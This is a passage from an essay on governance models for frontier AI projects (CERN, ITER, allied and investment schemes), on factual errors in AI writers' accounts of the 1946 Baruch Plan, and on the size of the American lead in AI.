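CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, a fusion experiment under construction in the south of France, are better-known precedents than Intelsat. They let governments share machines that few could afford alone, and scientists from rival countries have worked on both. "CERN for AI" has become a popular name for almost any international AI project, including some that would work very differently from CERN. Other writers have used fighter jets and the stock market as models.

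### What CERN shares and what it leaves out

CERN took shape soon after the talks on atomic control ended. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO to help countries set up regional research laboratories, and twelve European countries founded CERN under a convention that came into force in September 1954. The members share the machines and the results. Each pays according to its national income and has one vote in the governing council, whereas votes in Intelsat followed investment. The convention requires CERN to keep to fundamental research, stay out of work for military purposes, and publish its results or make them generally available.

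These restrictions made sharing fairly easy. A government lost little when a rival read about a new particle, so CERN could work with Soviet physicists during the Cold War and with Chinese ones later. But CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. The convention doesn't stop anyone from building a competing machine, and Germany and the United States have both run large accelerators.

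Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds CERN a useful comparison on funding. Accelerators became too expensive for a university and then for a small country, and so are the computing clusters that train frontier AI becoming. CERN also grew one machine at a time, so its members could see how each had worked before they paid for the next. But frontier AI has many more military uses than particle physics, and a thief could copy a model. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

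His objection is weaker against a laboratory that only studied safety. In 2023 some researchers proposed an international safety project modelled on CERN and ITER, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. Rivals could share much of its work, but the staff would need to examine advanced models, and companies might refuse access because someone could copy the weights. Even a project limited to safety would need more secrecy than CERN does.

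### Brundage's secure "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage, who had recently left a policy job at OpenAI, proposed a far more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a December 2024 blog post. He wants companies and countries to pool their resources in one civilian project that would gradually become the world's leading AI developer. A small coalition would begin by designing secure chips and data centres. It would then speed up safety research and agree on a plan for building AI much more intelligent than people while keeping it aligned with human values. It would build such AI only after completing these steps, and would then distribute "distilled" versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate a large one, around the world.

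One of his reasons is fairness. Everyone is exposed to the risks of superhuman AI, so everyone should benefit from it, and neither a company's shareholders nor a single country's citizens should decide how to build it. He also thinks competition wastes scarce talent. The best security engineer can now help only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. Like MacAskill, he also wants the project to be far enough ahead to take its time over safety.

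Brundage puts security first because thieves would probably steal any abilities that the project developed without it. He says today's AI data centres are either large and insecure or secure and small. Chips have some features that protect a model while it runs, but these are impractical for the biggest models. AI companies have little power to demand better protections from chipmakers when chips are scarce, so governments would have to insist on them. Companies might share a guarded site and its power supply while keeping separate chips, and the US National Security Agency could regularly attack the defences to test them. Each researcher might learn only part of the project's methods, so that a single defector could not take everything.

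Brundage's project would keep CERN's civilian purpose and shared machines, but it would be far more secretive than a laboratory that publishes its results. He argues that it should be open about how it is run while guarding its models. He also wants strong protection for whistleblowers and clear rules on who can change the AI's goals. He admits, however, that dividing up knowledge within the project might make it impossible for outsiders to trust it, and that close government involvement could turn it into an arm of the national security state, or make it look like one. Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about this if they learned that the NSA was testing the project's defences.

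Rendall and colleagues group Brundage's proposal with international monopolies in the style of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. That fairly describes his goal, though he would start with a small coalition instead of a universal treaty. His general definition leaves open which countries would join, how they would make decisions, and how far the project would replace existing companies. The United States and the Soviet Union would have had to settle very similar questions in 1946. He thinks the main obstacle to support is the lack of a detailed plan that suits companies and governments. His first step, secure data centres, doesn't depend on settling these questions, because the centres would be worth having even if the project never went ahead.

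### ITER and the price of sharing out the work

ITER is better evidence than CERN that rival powers can belong to the same project. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to cooperate on fusion, a year before Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's offer to share missile defence. Fusion was easier to share, probably because useful results were decades away and nobody expected the reactor to decide a war. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006. Russia has remained a member even after invading Ukraine in 2022.

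The European Union bears about 45% of ITER's construction cost and each of the other members about 9%. Members pay mostly in kind, by having their own factories make parts and shipping them to France. Governments like this because the money is spent at home and their industries learn how to build a fusion reactor. But the parts have to fit together very precisely, and one late or faulty component can delay the rest.

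In 2006 ITER's planners expected to switch the machine on in 2016, at a construction cost of about €5 billion. Under the schedule its managers announced in July 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the machine will not run on its full fusion fuel until 2039. The new schedule added about €5 billion to a cost that most estimates already put above €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member pays its own manufacturers.

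An AI project could not survive delays like these. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that the cost of the leading computing cluster grows by a factor of 1.9 every year. If a group of countries budgeted for the leading cluster but opened its own two years late, the leading cluster would by then cost 3.6 times as much, and the group would have little more than a quarter of the money it needed.

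Sharing the work might cause fewer problems in AI than in fusion, though. AI chips are standard products, so if one member's delivery were late, the others could still train a smaller model. Slow negotiation is probably the greater danger. ITER's members took 21 years after the Geneva summit to sign an agreement, while Intelsat's founders signed theirs two years after the American law that created Comsat.

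Hardly anyone in AI governance proposes ITER as a model by itself. The MAGIC proposal and the 2023 proposal for a safety project both cite it together with CERN. Brundage lists it among other interesting analogies, and Belfield brings it up mainly to explain why frontier AI is different. Abecassis and colleagues include it among five precedents with strengths and weaknesses, and say that all five would need major changes to work quickly enough. These writers use ITER as evidence that large international projects are possible, and none of them recommends copying its management.

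### An American project with allied partners

Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States led it, an American company was the main contractor, and allies such as Britain, Norway and Australia shared the cost. Allies in a higher tier paid more and received more of the technology. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to what he expects a leading AI cluster to cost by about 2030. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending, so this model does not avoid ITER's problems.

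Belfield's partnership of governments and companies would start with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of chips before it went on sale, train one frontier model, and then decide whether to pay for another, probably every one or two years. People in member countries could use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations could receive copies under close supervision. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations, which is close to what the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed.

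If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would not ban them. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the partnership, which would pass them on once it had trained its model. Companies could still build smaller models or adapt the shared one. This might produce a near-monopoly among the allies without a treaty that forbids anyone to train AI, though the effect on a company that couldn't buy the chips might be much the same.

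Belfield compares private, national and allied projects. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, but below a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

The allies would have much less formal power than under MacAskill's plan. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, because any voting system could lead to deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. Allies could complain or withdraw, but a country that withdrew would leave the machines behind, because the data centres would be in the United States.

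One of Belfield's main arguments for including allies is that China would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because an American president would find it hard to persuade every partner in secret. The partners could also share some test results with China as reassurance. But China has less reason to feel reassured if the president doesn't need the partners' consent. For the argument to hold, the United States would have to give its allies a real power to refuse, which Belfield thinks is unlikely.

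### A project without either superpower

Belfield also considers what the allies might do if the United States shut them out. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. A joint project could build on these proposals, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls such a project very much a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China.

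A year later, Abecassis and colleagues made this second-best option their main proposal. Their memo, which Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, is about "bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI that are too small to keep up with the frontier on their own. Its many contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier called the Baruch Plan worth exploring, and Hatz, who reviewed the literature on the nuclear analogy. The proposal is meant to keep bridge powers from depending on American or Chinese AI. Unlike Baruch's, it isn't meant to stop anyone from building anything.

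According to the memo, if these countries rely on foreign AI, the supplier could raise prices, copy their data or cut them off, but if they avoid it, their economies and armed forces could fall behind. Models that anyone can download for free are a partial solution, but Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to restrict these once they become dangerous enough. They therefore propose that the countries pool computing power, researchers and specialised data to train frontier models in a few shared facilities, with each member contributing money, equipment or people. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' supervision, so it wouldn't have to wait for every government to agree.

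The main difficulty is scale. According to the memo, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, this would be a large improvement, but still less than half of the US total in October 2025. The EU has committed more than €20 billion, which would pay for roughly one leading cluster at the price the memo projects for 2028, though the memo's notes cite forecasts several times higher.

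Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever design can partly make up for less computing power, as it did for China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, though they concede both remained behind the frontier. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure makes the talent look easier to recruit than it is, because it includes people born elsewhere who have settled in California. The project would also depend on American chips, as stated in the notes, so Washington could cut off its supply.

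The memo argues that the investment would be worthwhile even if the project never caught up, since members would gain data, infrastructure and skilled people. That is probably true, and it makes the project less risky than most of the alternatives. But a successful project would add another frontier developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would compete for researchers by being more responsible, which might push other developers to improve too. A government that feared losing its lead could just as easily speed up.

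### Shares in the companies that already exist

In 2025 Bostrom proposed a model he calls open global investment, in which private companies would develop AGI and people, pension funds and governments worldwide would buy shares in them. It would not need a new international laboratory. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product or halt development. In return it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present system is already fairly close to this model.

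The shared-ownership model could have several competing companies or only one. In the single-company version, governments would subsidise the company and restrict its competitors' access to chips, and it could buy those competitors. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could own shares up to a limit of perhaps 20% per country. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the US government broke its promises.

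Bostrom prefers this model to a national "Manhattan Project" partly because it would include more people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, its coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

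This comparison works better for profits than for power. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that there might be three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90% of the shares had one vote, 9% had ten and 1% had a thousand, every 100 shares would carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and the owners of the thousand-vote shares would have 85% of them. A government that bought a fifth of the one-vote shares would get 18% of the profits but only 1.5% of the votes.

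Bostrom's case against the CERN and Intelsat models is mainly practical. Property law and stock markets already exist, and powerful investors have a selfish reason to defend them. A new treaty organisation would be untested and might take years to set up, which matters most if AGI is close. International bodies are often slow, and none runs a frontier AI project today. An organisation that recruited from nearly 200 countries would also struggle to keep secrets. In 2014 Bostrom had doubted that rivals would collaborate on a technology that mattered for security, and his new model avoids this problem because they would only have to invest.

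The weak point is the promise not to expropriate. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. China would consider both before investing much in an American AGI company. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own programmes even if they owned many shares, and claims only that they might pursue them less urgently. He thinks a national project or a closed private company would give them a stronger reason to compete, which seems right.

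### Who must stop, who may join and who decides

These models differ most in whether they stop others from developing the technology, whether they admit rivals, and who controls what they produce. The table also includes the Atomic Development Authority and MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI.

| Model | Stops outside development? | Includes rivals? | Who controls the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Yes, for dangerous atomic work | Yes | The international body |
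| CERN | No | Their scientists can usually take part | Nobody, since it publishes its results |
| ITER | No | Yes | The members, who share the know-how |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | Aims to outgrow other projects | Undecided | The project, which would distribute smaller models |
| Belfield's partnership | Perhaps eventually, by buying the best chips | No | The American government |
| Abecassis and colleagues | No | Leaves out both superpowers | The members, on terms the founders would set |
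| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, for members' largest training runs | China could join later | The United States, with founders' consent on major decisions |
| Open global investment | Only by hindering competitors, in one version | Yes, as shareholders | The company, under the host country's laws |

CERN, ITER and open global investment can include rivals largely because they let every country keep its own programme. A government that joins ITER can still build a fusion reactor at home, so it loses only some money if its partners let it down. Belfield's and MacAskill's proposals would limit outside development more, and both begin without China. The Atomic Development Authority was meant to include the Soviet Union and stop its national programme, and MAGIC would do the same with China. This is much harder to negotiate, because a country that stops its own work has nothing to fall back on if the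 international body fails or turns against it.

Whether the easier models are good enough depends on which danger matters most. Wider share ownership would help if the main danger is that one country keeps all the profits, and a bridge-power project would help if the main danger is dependence on foreign suppliers. Neither would do much to prevent a rival from losing control of a superintelligence. Bostrom says governments could add arms control agreements to his model, and Belfield leaves room for agreements with adversaries in his last phase. Either plan would then need China to accept limits on its own AI, and neither CERN nor ITER ever needed that kind of consent from a member.

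## What writers on AI get wrong about the Baruch Plan

Most writers on AI get the outline of events in 1946 right, but supporters, critics and scholars all get details wrong. Some errors hardly matter, such as Summerscales's statement that the UNAEC dissolved in 1949 instead of 1952. Others affect the argument, because a writer who misstates what the United States offered, or why the Soviet Union refused it, will also misjudge what a plan for AI would have to do differently.

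### Two documents with different authors

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper on cooperation among AI policy researchers, treats the Baruch Plan as an early effort by scientists who were dismayed by the bomb. That description fits the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer largely drafted, much better than the plan. The two are easy to confuse because they share most of their design, and Baruch ended his speech by offering the other delegations copies of the report. But different people were responsible for them. According to Rydell's *Going for Baruch*, none of Oppenheimer, Acheson and Lilienthal supported Baruch's appointment. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and assembled his own team, which included a publicist.

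Stix and Maas contrast this failure with the success of the scientists who later opposed missile defences. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Distinguishing the earlier scientists' proposal from Baruch's version probably strengthens the contrast, since those scientists had lost control of their proposal by June 1946. The failure of Baruch's version is therefore only limited evidence about how their original proposal would have fared.

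Summerscales confuses the documents in another way, writing that Truman appointed Baruch the day before submitting the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the United Nations. That report went to Secretary of State Byrnes in March, and the proposal that reached the United Nations in June was Baruch's. Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, says Oppenheimer wrote the report with the Secretary of State and the head of the American atomic commission. Acheson was Under Secretary of State, and the commission did not exist yet. Guerreschi's description makes the report look more like settled American policy than it was.

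Writers can also exaggerate the differences. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry. But in his speech, Baruch wanted the Authority to bring the world's uranium and thorium "under its dominion", and he left the exact form of control to depend on the deposit. He did ask for little interference with private business, but only once a system of control was in place. Rydell's description of Baruch as more ambiguous about who should own the mines is closer to the text.

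Historians disagree about why Baruch made his changes. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted to be seen as the plan's author, to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word, or to keep some of the industry privately owned. They also cite a historian who thinks Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

The distinction matters to anyone designing an AI treaty mainly because a treaty could copy the international ownership the consultants proposed without Baruch's punishments. It is much less certain that the report alone would have done better with the Soviets. Summerscales says they were cautiously interested in it, but in August 1945, months before the consultants began work, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

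### What Bohr proposed

Hatz makes a similar mistake about Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, which she groups with the two American plans. She writes that each proposed that nations surrender the technology to an international organization with a monopoly on dangerous work. This is true of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and roughly true of the Baruch Plan, but not of Bohr's appeals.

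Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe Bohr's ideas quite differently. In his July 1944 memorandum, Bohr asked for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. He gave no details about inspection, raw materials or existing weapons. Several other proposals came between his and Baruch's, including one by the State Department officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, which Byrnes presented to the Soviets in Moscow.

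| Proposal | International control | American bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr, July 1944 | Exchange of information and a guarantee of security, without details | No details |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Free exchange of science, with international inspection | No details |
| Bush, November 1945 | Exchange of science first, then gradual inspection | Converted to peaceful uses in the last stage |
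| Cohen and Pasvolsky, December 1945 | Based on Bush's plan, but a new stage could begin before the last one was complete | As in Bush's plan |
| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Ownership and operation of dangerous work | Given up at a stage left open |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Ownership or management of dangerous work | Given up once controls were working |

Hatz's main point, that a new technology can make radical proposals respectable for a time, still holds after the correction, because the two plans of 1946 are enough to support it. But her wording obscures the more modest options. Bush's plan relied on inspectors and left the plants in national hands, so it resembles the current draft treaties on AI chips more closely than Baruch's plan does. The Soviet Union never had the chance to reject Bush's version in the UNAEC, because the United States had already replaced it.

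### What the United States offered, and when

ControlAI writes that the plan "proposed the complete nuclear disarmament of the US" but does not mention any stages, so a reader could easily conclude that the United States offered to disarm at once. The United States would have disarmed only once the controls were working. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a stricter condition, that the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

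This omission weakens ControlAI's argument. The Soviet Union refused to open its territory first and wait for the Americans to disarm later, and even a government that cared little about sovereignty might have done the same. A general reluctance to give up sovereignty would be a good explanation if the Soviet Union had refused an offer of immediate disarmament.

Some accounts lean towards the opposite error, that the United States offered nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe come close when they describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan. In their reading, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium resources while the United States gave nothing in return at that point, and the Americans could have abandoned the process with little loss. The United States offered somewhat more than this in the speech, as reproduced at Atomic Archive. The uranium survey would cover the whole world. The United States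 promised to share the information needed to understand its proposals during the talks, and more after the treaty was ratified and the Authority existed. It would also yield control of its own atomic activities to the Authority as each stage required.

These promises were worth something, since a country cannot take information back once it has shared it. But they were vague, and the United States would give up its bombs last. In July 1946 Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until it was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. The law gave precedence to any later treaty on international control, so it did not contradict Baruch's plan, but Wu thinks the restrictions may have made other countries doubt that the United States was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that the early risks fell mostly on the Soviet Union therefore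 stands, though it is fairer to say that the Soviet Union was offered little in return than that it was offered nothing.

### How many bombs, and how long a lead

The stockpile Baruch offered to give up was tiny. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at about seven bombs at the end of 1946. Another common count, based on figures the government later declassified, is nine for mid-1946. Summerscales rightly calls it only a handful.

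The size of the American arsenal affects how one reads the dispute over stages. In 1946 the United States could have destroyed all its bombs and soon replaced most of what it lost, because its real advantage lay in its plants and knowledge. But a delay would have made the arsenal far more important, since by 1949 it held more than 100 bombs. If the stages had taken three years and production had continued until the end, the Soviet Union would have spent that time opening its mines to inspectors while the American stockpile grew more than tenfold.

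Guerreschi overstates how fast nuclear weapons improved. He writes that they became 3,000 times more destructive within six years of Hiroshima, and compares this with the growth of AI. The United States did not test a hydrogen bomb until November 1952, more than seven years after Hiroshima, and that device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb about 3,000 times as powerful came only in 1961. Correcting the error removes a striking parallel with AI but does not affect his case for a treaty.

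American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb varied widely. Bush and Conant advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Groves thought it could take up to two decades. Baruch told the UNAEC that another country might need "several years" to make a bomb from scratch, though he privately expected decades.

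The Soviet test of August 1949 came a little over four years after the first American one, so Bush and Conant's estimate was almost exactly right. Officials in Washington did not share a single estimate, and a writer who quotes only one of them can make the American negotiators look either reckless or well informed.

### The vote of 1946 and the veto of 1948

Guerreschi writes that the Security Council veto impeded the plan and that negotiations lasted one or two years. Zaidi and Dafoe are much more careful with the history, but they place the final vote of December 1946 in the Security Council and describe the two abstentions as an effective veto.

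The vote on the Baruch Plan took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, where no member had a veto, and passed ten to none with two abstentions. The Soviet Union did not use its veto until 1948, when it blocked a Security Council resolution to approve the Commission's reports. By then the Commission had reported an impasse. The talks lasted more than three years, not one or two.

Zaidi and Dafoe's mistake about which body voted is harmless, since none of their lessons depends on it. They also have a point about the abstentions. Everyone knew that the Soviet Union could block the plan at the next step, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives this as the reason the plan was not adopted. Historians can reasonably ask how much the threat of a veto shaped the talks before 1948.

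The correction matters a great deal for Guerreschi's argument because his remedy, majority voting, had already failed to bring Moscow in when the UNAEC used it. He also calls the Soviet counterproposal "similar" to the American one, which implies that the two sides disagreed only about procedure. But Gromyko's draft put disarmament first and had no Authority to own the plants, and a better voting rule would not have removed those differences.

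### Why Moscow refused

Guerreschi blames the plan's failure on the veto that the great powers already had. Other writers concentrate on Baruch's demand to remove that veto in atomic matters, which Summerscales calls onerous and the most important of Baruch's changes. The demand did cause trouble, but the Soviet Union objected to much more than that.

OSTI reports that Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Wu identifies three disputes that persisted through the negotiations: who would control atomic energy, in what order the stages would come, and how to enforce the rules. The veto was an issue only in the dispute over enforcement. Rydell writes that the plan would have taken away the Soviet option of building a bomb and opened the country to intrusive inspection, in return for a hope that the Americans would disarm.

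Soviet documents at the Wilson Center support this wider reading. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The Soviet Union was willing, at least in public, to discuss inspection while it still rejected the American plan. The order of the steps was still a problem in November 1948, more than two years after Baruch's speech. The Soviet delegation's instructions that month dismissed a proposal for national quotas on atomic production as useless unless the bomb was prohibited.

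Some of the plan's critics also attribute its failure to a single cause, as RAND does with the fear of lasting American dominance. Molotov did voice this fear in a speech to the General Assembly on 29 October 1946. He called the plan a device for maintaining the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

Stalin's own view is harder to establish. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. This is a participant's recollection, published by his son in 2009, so it needs some caution, but it fits the crash programme of 1945. If Gromyko was right, a fairer plan would probably have failed too, and RAND's advice to avoid locking in one country's lead, though sensible, would not have been enough in 1946. If he was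 wrong, better terms might have helped. RAND's explanation is therefore disputed, but it has not been shown to be wrong.

In 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also put part of the blame on the United States for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. The United States did make at least one direct approach, though it was far less than the sustained talks Oppenheimer had in mind. On 20 November 1946 a Soviet official told Stalin that the American ambassador wanted to see him and had said that Truman was interested in the control of atomic energy.

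### Whether the Authority was a world government

Guerreschi's boldest claim is that the plan amounted to "nothing less than a federal and democratic world government". He argues that a body with a monopoly on atomic weapons would have had a monopoly on violence, which defines a state. He also describes a governing body of 11 states, modelled on the Security Council but without vetoes, and says the Authority's control would eventually extend to chemical and biological weapons.

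Baruch's speech does not support most of this. It gives no membership or voting rules for the Authority's governing body, and it calls for an international staff chosen mainly for competence. Baruch said only that he hoped success with the atom would make it possible to prevent the use of chemical and biological weapons too. The Authority would have had no legislature and no general power over taxes, trade or ordinary armies. A country that gave up atomic weapons would have kept its tanks and bombers, so the Authority would not have had a monopoly on violence.

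Plans for an actual world government were quite different from the Baruch Plan. Baratta (2024), in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race*, describes one that the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published in 1958. Their General Assembly would have represented the world's people and passed binding laws. An executive council would have replaced the Security Council, and after ten years of disarmament, only a world force would have been armed.

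But the comparison with government has some basis, and some of the people involved made it themselves. Oppenheimer told Baruch that an effective plan needed "world government in the field of atomic energy". He thought international law had to apply to individuals, as American federal law does, and that the Authority could have sovereign powers over atomic energy that no veto could block. Baruch took up part of this when he suggested punishing individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He also wanted national atomic agencies to be subordinate to the Authority where necessary.

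As Baratta explains, however, Oppenheimer never supported a world state or scrapping the United Nations Charter. Acheson was openly contemptuous of the idea of world government. At a meeting in May 1946, he said that a government works only if about 95% of the people accept it, and gave British rule in Ireland, Palestine and India as examples of what happens otherwise.

Calling the Authority a government for one field is therefore defensible, but calling it a "federal and democratic world government" is a mistake. Guerreschi cannot cite the plan as a precedent for the very broad organisation he wants, because no great power proposed anything like it in 1946. Critics also cannot simply object that international control means world government, since an international body could take over a dangerous technology without governing everything else.

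### An owner, not only an inspector

Guerreschi exaggerates the Authority's political powers but understates its industrial ones. In his account, national programmes, public or private, would have built the new atomic plants, and the Authority would have licensed and overseen them. This would make the Authority a strict version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He also says the Authority would not have pursued more destructive weapons, although Baruch wanted to give it the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

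The speech explicitly required the Authority to manage the "actual operation" of the dangerous plants, in addition to inspection, and to own the material they produced. The introduction to Summerscales's history gives a similar impression to Guerreschi's by describing the plan as a framework of safeguards, verification and oversight, though the history later explains the difference in ownership.

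This correction probably matters most for AI. Countries that accepted IAEA inspectors kept their own plants, so the Authority's failure is not evidence that rivals will reject inspectors, and the IAEA's survival is not evidence that Baruch's idea eventually worked. A writer who thinks of the Authority as an early IAEA may draw either conclusion. The IAEA is a better precedent than the Baruch Plan for an inspectorate for AI chips. A laboratory like MAGIC would do the dangerous work itself, so its closer precedent is the Authority, which was never created.

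International ownership would not have solved everything either. Rydell points out that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the most notorious illicit nuclear network, got his sensitive knowledge from URENCO, a uranium enrichment company that several countries owned together. The technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

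## Whether the American lead in AI resembles the atomic monopoly

The history of 1946 is a guide to AI only if the two situations are alike in the ways that shaped the talks. When Baruch negotiated, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so he could offer to give up a monopoly. The American government also owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so it could promise them to an international body without first asking a company. Officials in Washington did not know how long their lead would last, and their guesses ranged from three years to two decades.

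### How far other models trail

The United States has no monopoly on advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The Soviet Union took about four years to match the first American atomic test, so by these estimates the lead in AI is roughly a tenth as long.

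Neither estimate compares American and Chinese AI as a whole. Open models serve as a rough stand-in for Chinese AI because Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones. The estimated lag also depends a good deal on the models and tests chosen. In their 2025 memo on a project for middle-sized AI powers, Abecassis and colleagues put open models more than six months behind in one passage, and three months behind for some models and abilities in another. The British figure covers only cyber tasks, which matter for security but don't show how close Chinese models are in other areas, such as AI research.

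Both estimates also leave out systems that companies have not released. Abecassis and colleagues write that countries which buy access to closed models are already several months behind the frontier, presumably because developers use new models themselves before selling them. The gap between two countries' best systems is therefore

true gap = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

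where a delay is the time a company keeps a finished model to itself. If an American company waits six months and a Chinese company one month, a public gap of four months becomes a real gap of nine. If the delays are the other way round, China is a month ahead. Outsiders do not know these delays, and the two governments may not know them either.

Open models may also become a worse guide to how advanced Chinese AI is. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), Chinese AI companies that expand overseas could face restrictions on exporting their leading models. If Beijing kept the best ones at home, the gap between public American and Chinese models would grow even if China was catching up.

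### Why the lead in chips looks larger

Abecassis and colleagues, citing 2025 figures from Epoch AI, put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. On those figures, the United States has five times as much compute as China, which is a much more impressive lead than four months.

The underlying count is clearly incomplete, though. It lists the equivalent of 231,000 H100 chips in China, while Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling implies that China had about two million by the end of 2025. China's share may be too low, because owners of smuggled chips have the most reason to hide them, though the shares could still be roughly right if the count misses the same proportion of chips in both countries. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count by location would include in another country's total.

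A large lead in chips can go together with a small lead in models because knowledge spreads and methods improve. Suppose the follower knows the same methods as the leader and puts the same share of its chips into its largest training run. It can match one of the leader's models once growth in its effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, has made up for its smaller stock:

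lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

MIRI's researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three every year. If the follower's stock of chips also doubles every year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag with better algorithms only | Lag if the follower's chips also double yearly |
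|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months |

The reported gaps of four to seven months are shorter than a fivefold difference in compute would suggest. Either China has more compute than has been counted or its developers use it more efficiently. American companies blame distillation, saying that Chinese developers train on their models' outputs. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation that it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits a new architecture. Because distillation requires a better model to copy, it probably helps a follower more with catching up than with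 overtaking.

The American government is trying to use its lead in chips to extend its lead in models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts certain overseas data centres from renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such limits would mostly affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models, whereas blocking distillation would sooner slow the smaller updates between them.

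A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next flagship model, expected in November, was already late, and one source thought the rule could delay it into 2027. These predictions are anonymous and date from the rule's first weeks, but they suggest that the model gap measured in 2026 may be a poor guide to the gap in 2027.

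Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

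Officials have misjudged how long a technological lead would last before, as General Groves did with the atomic bomb. The clearest similarity between the American lead in AI and the atomic monopoly of 1946 is therefore the uncertainty about when rivals will catch up, even though outsiders can now test many of the rivals' products.

### Companies own the technology

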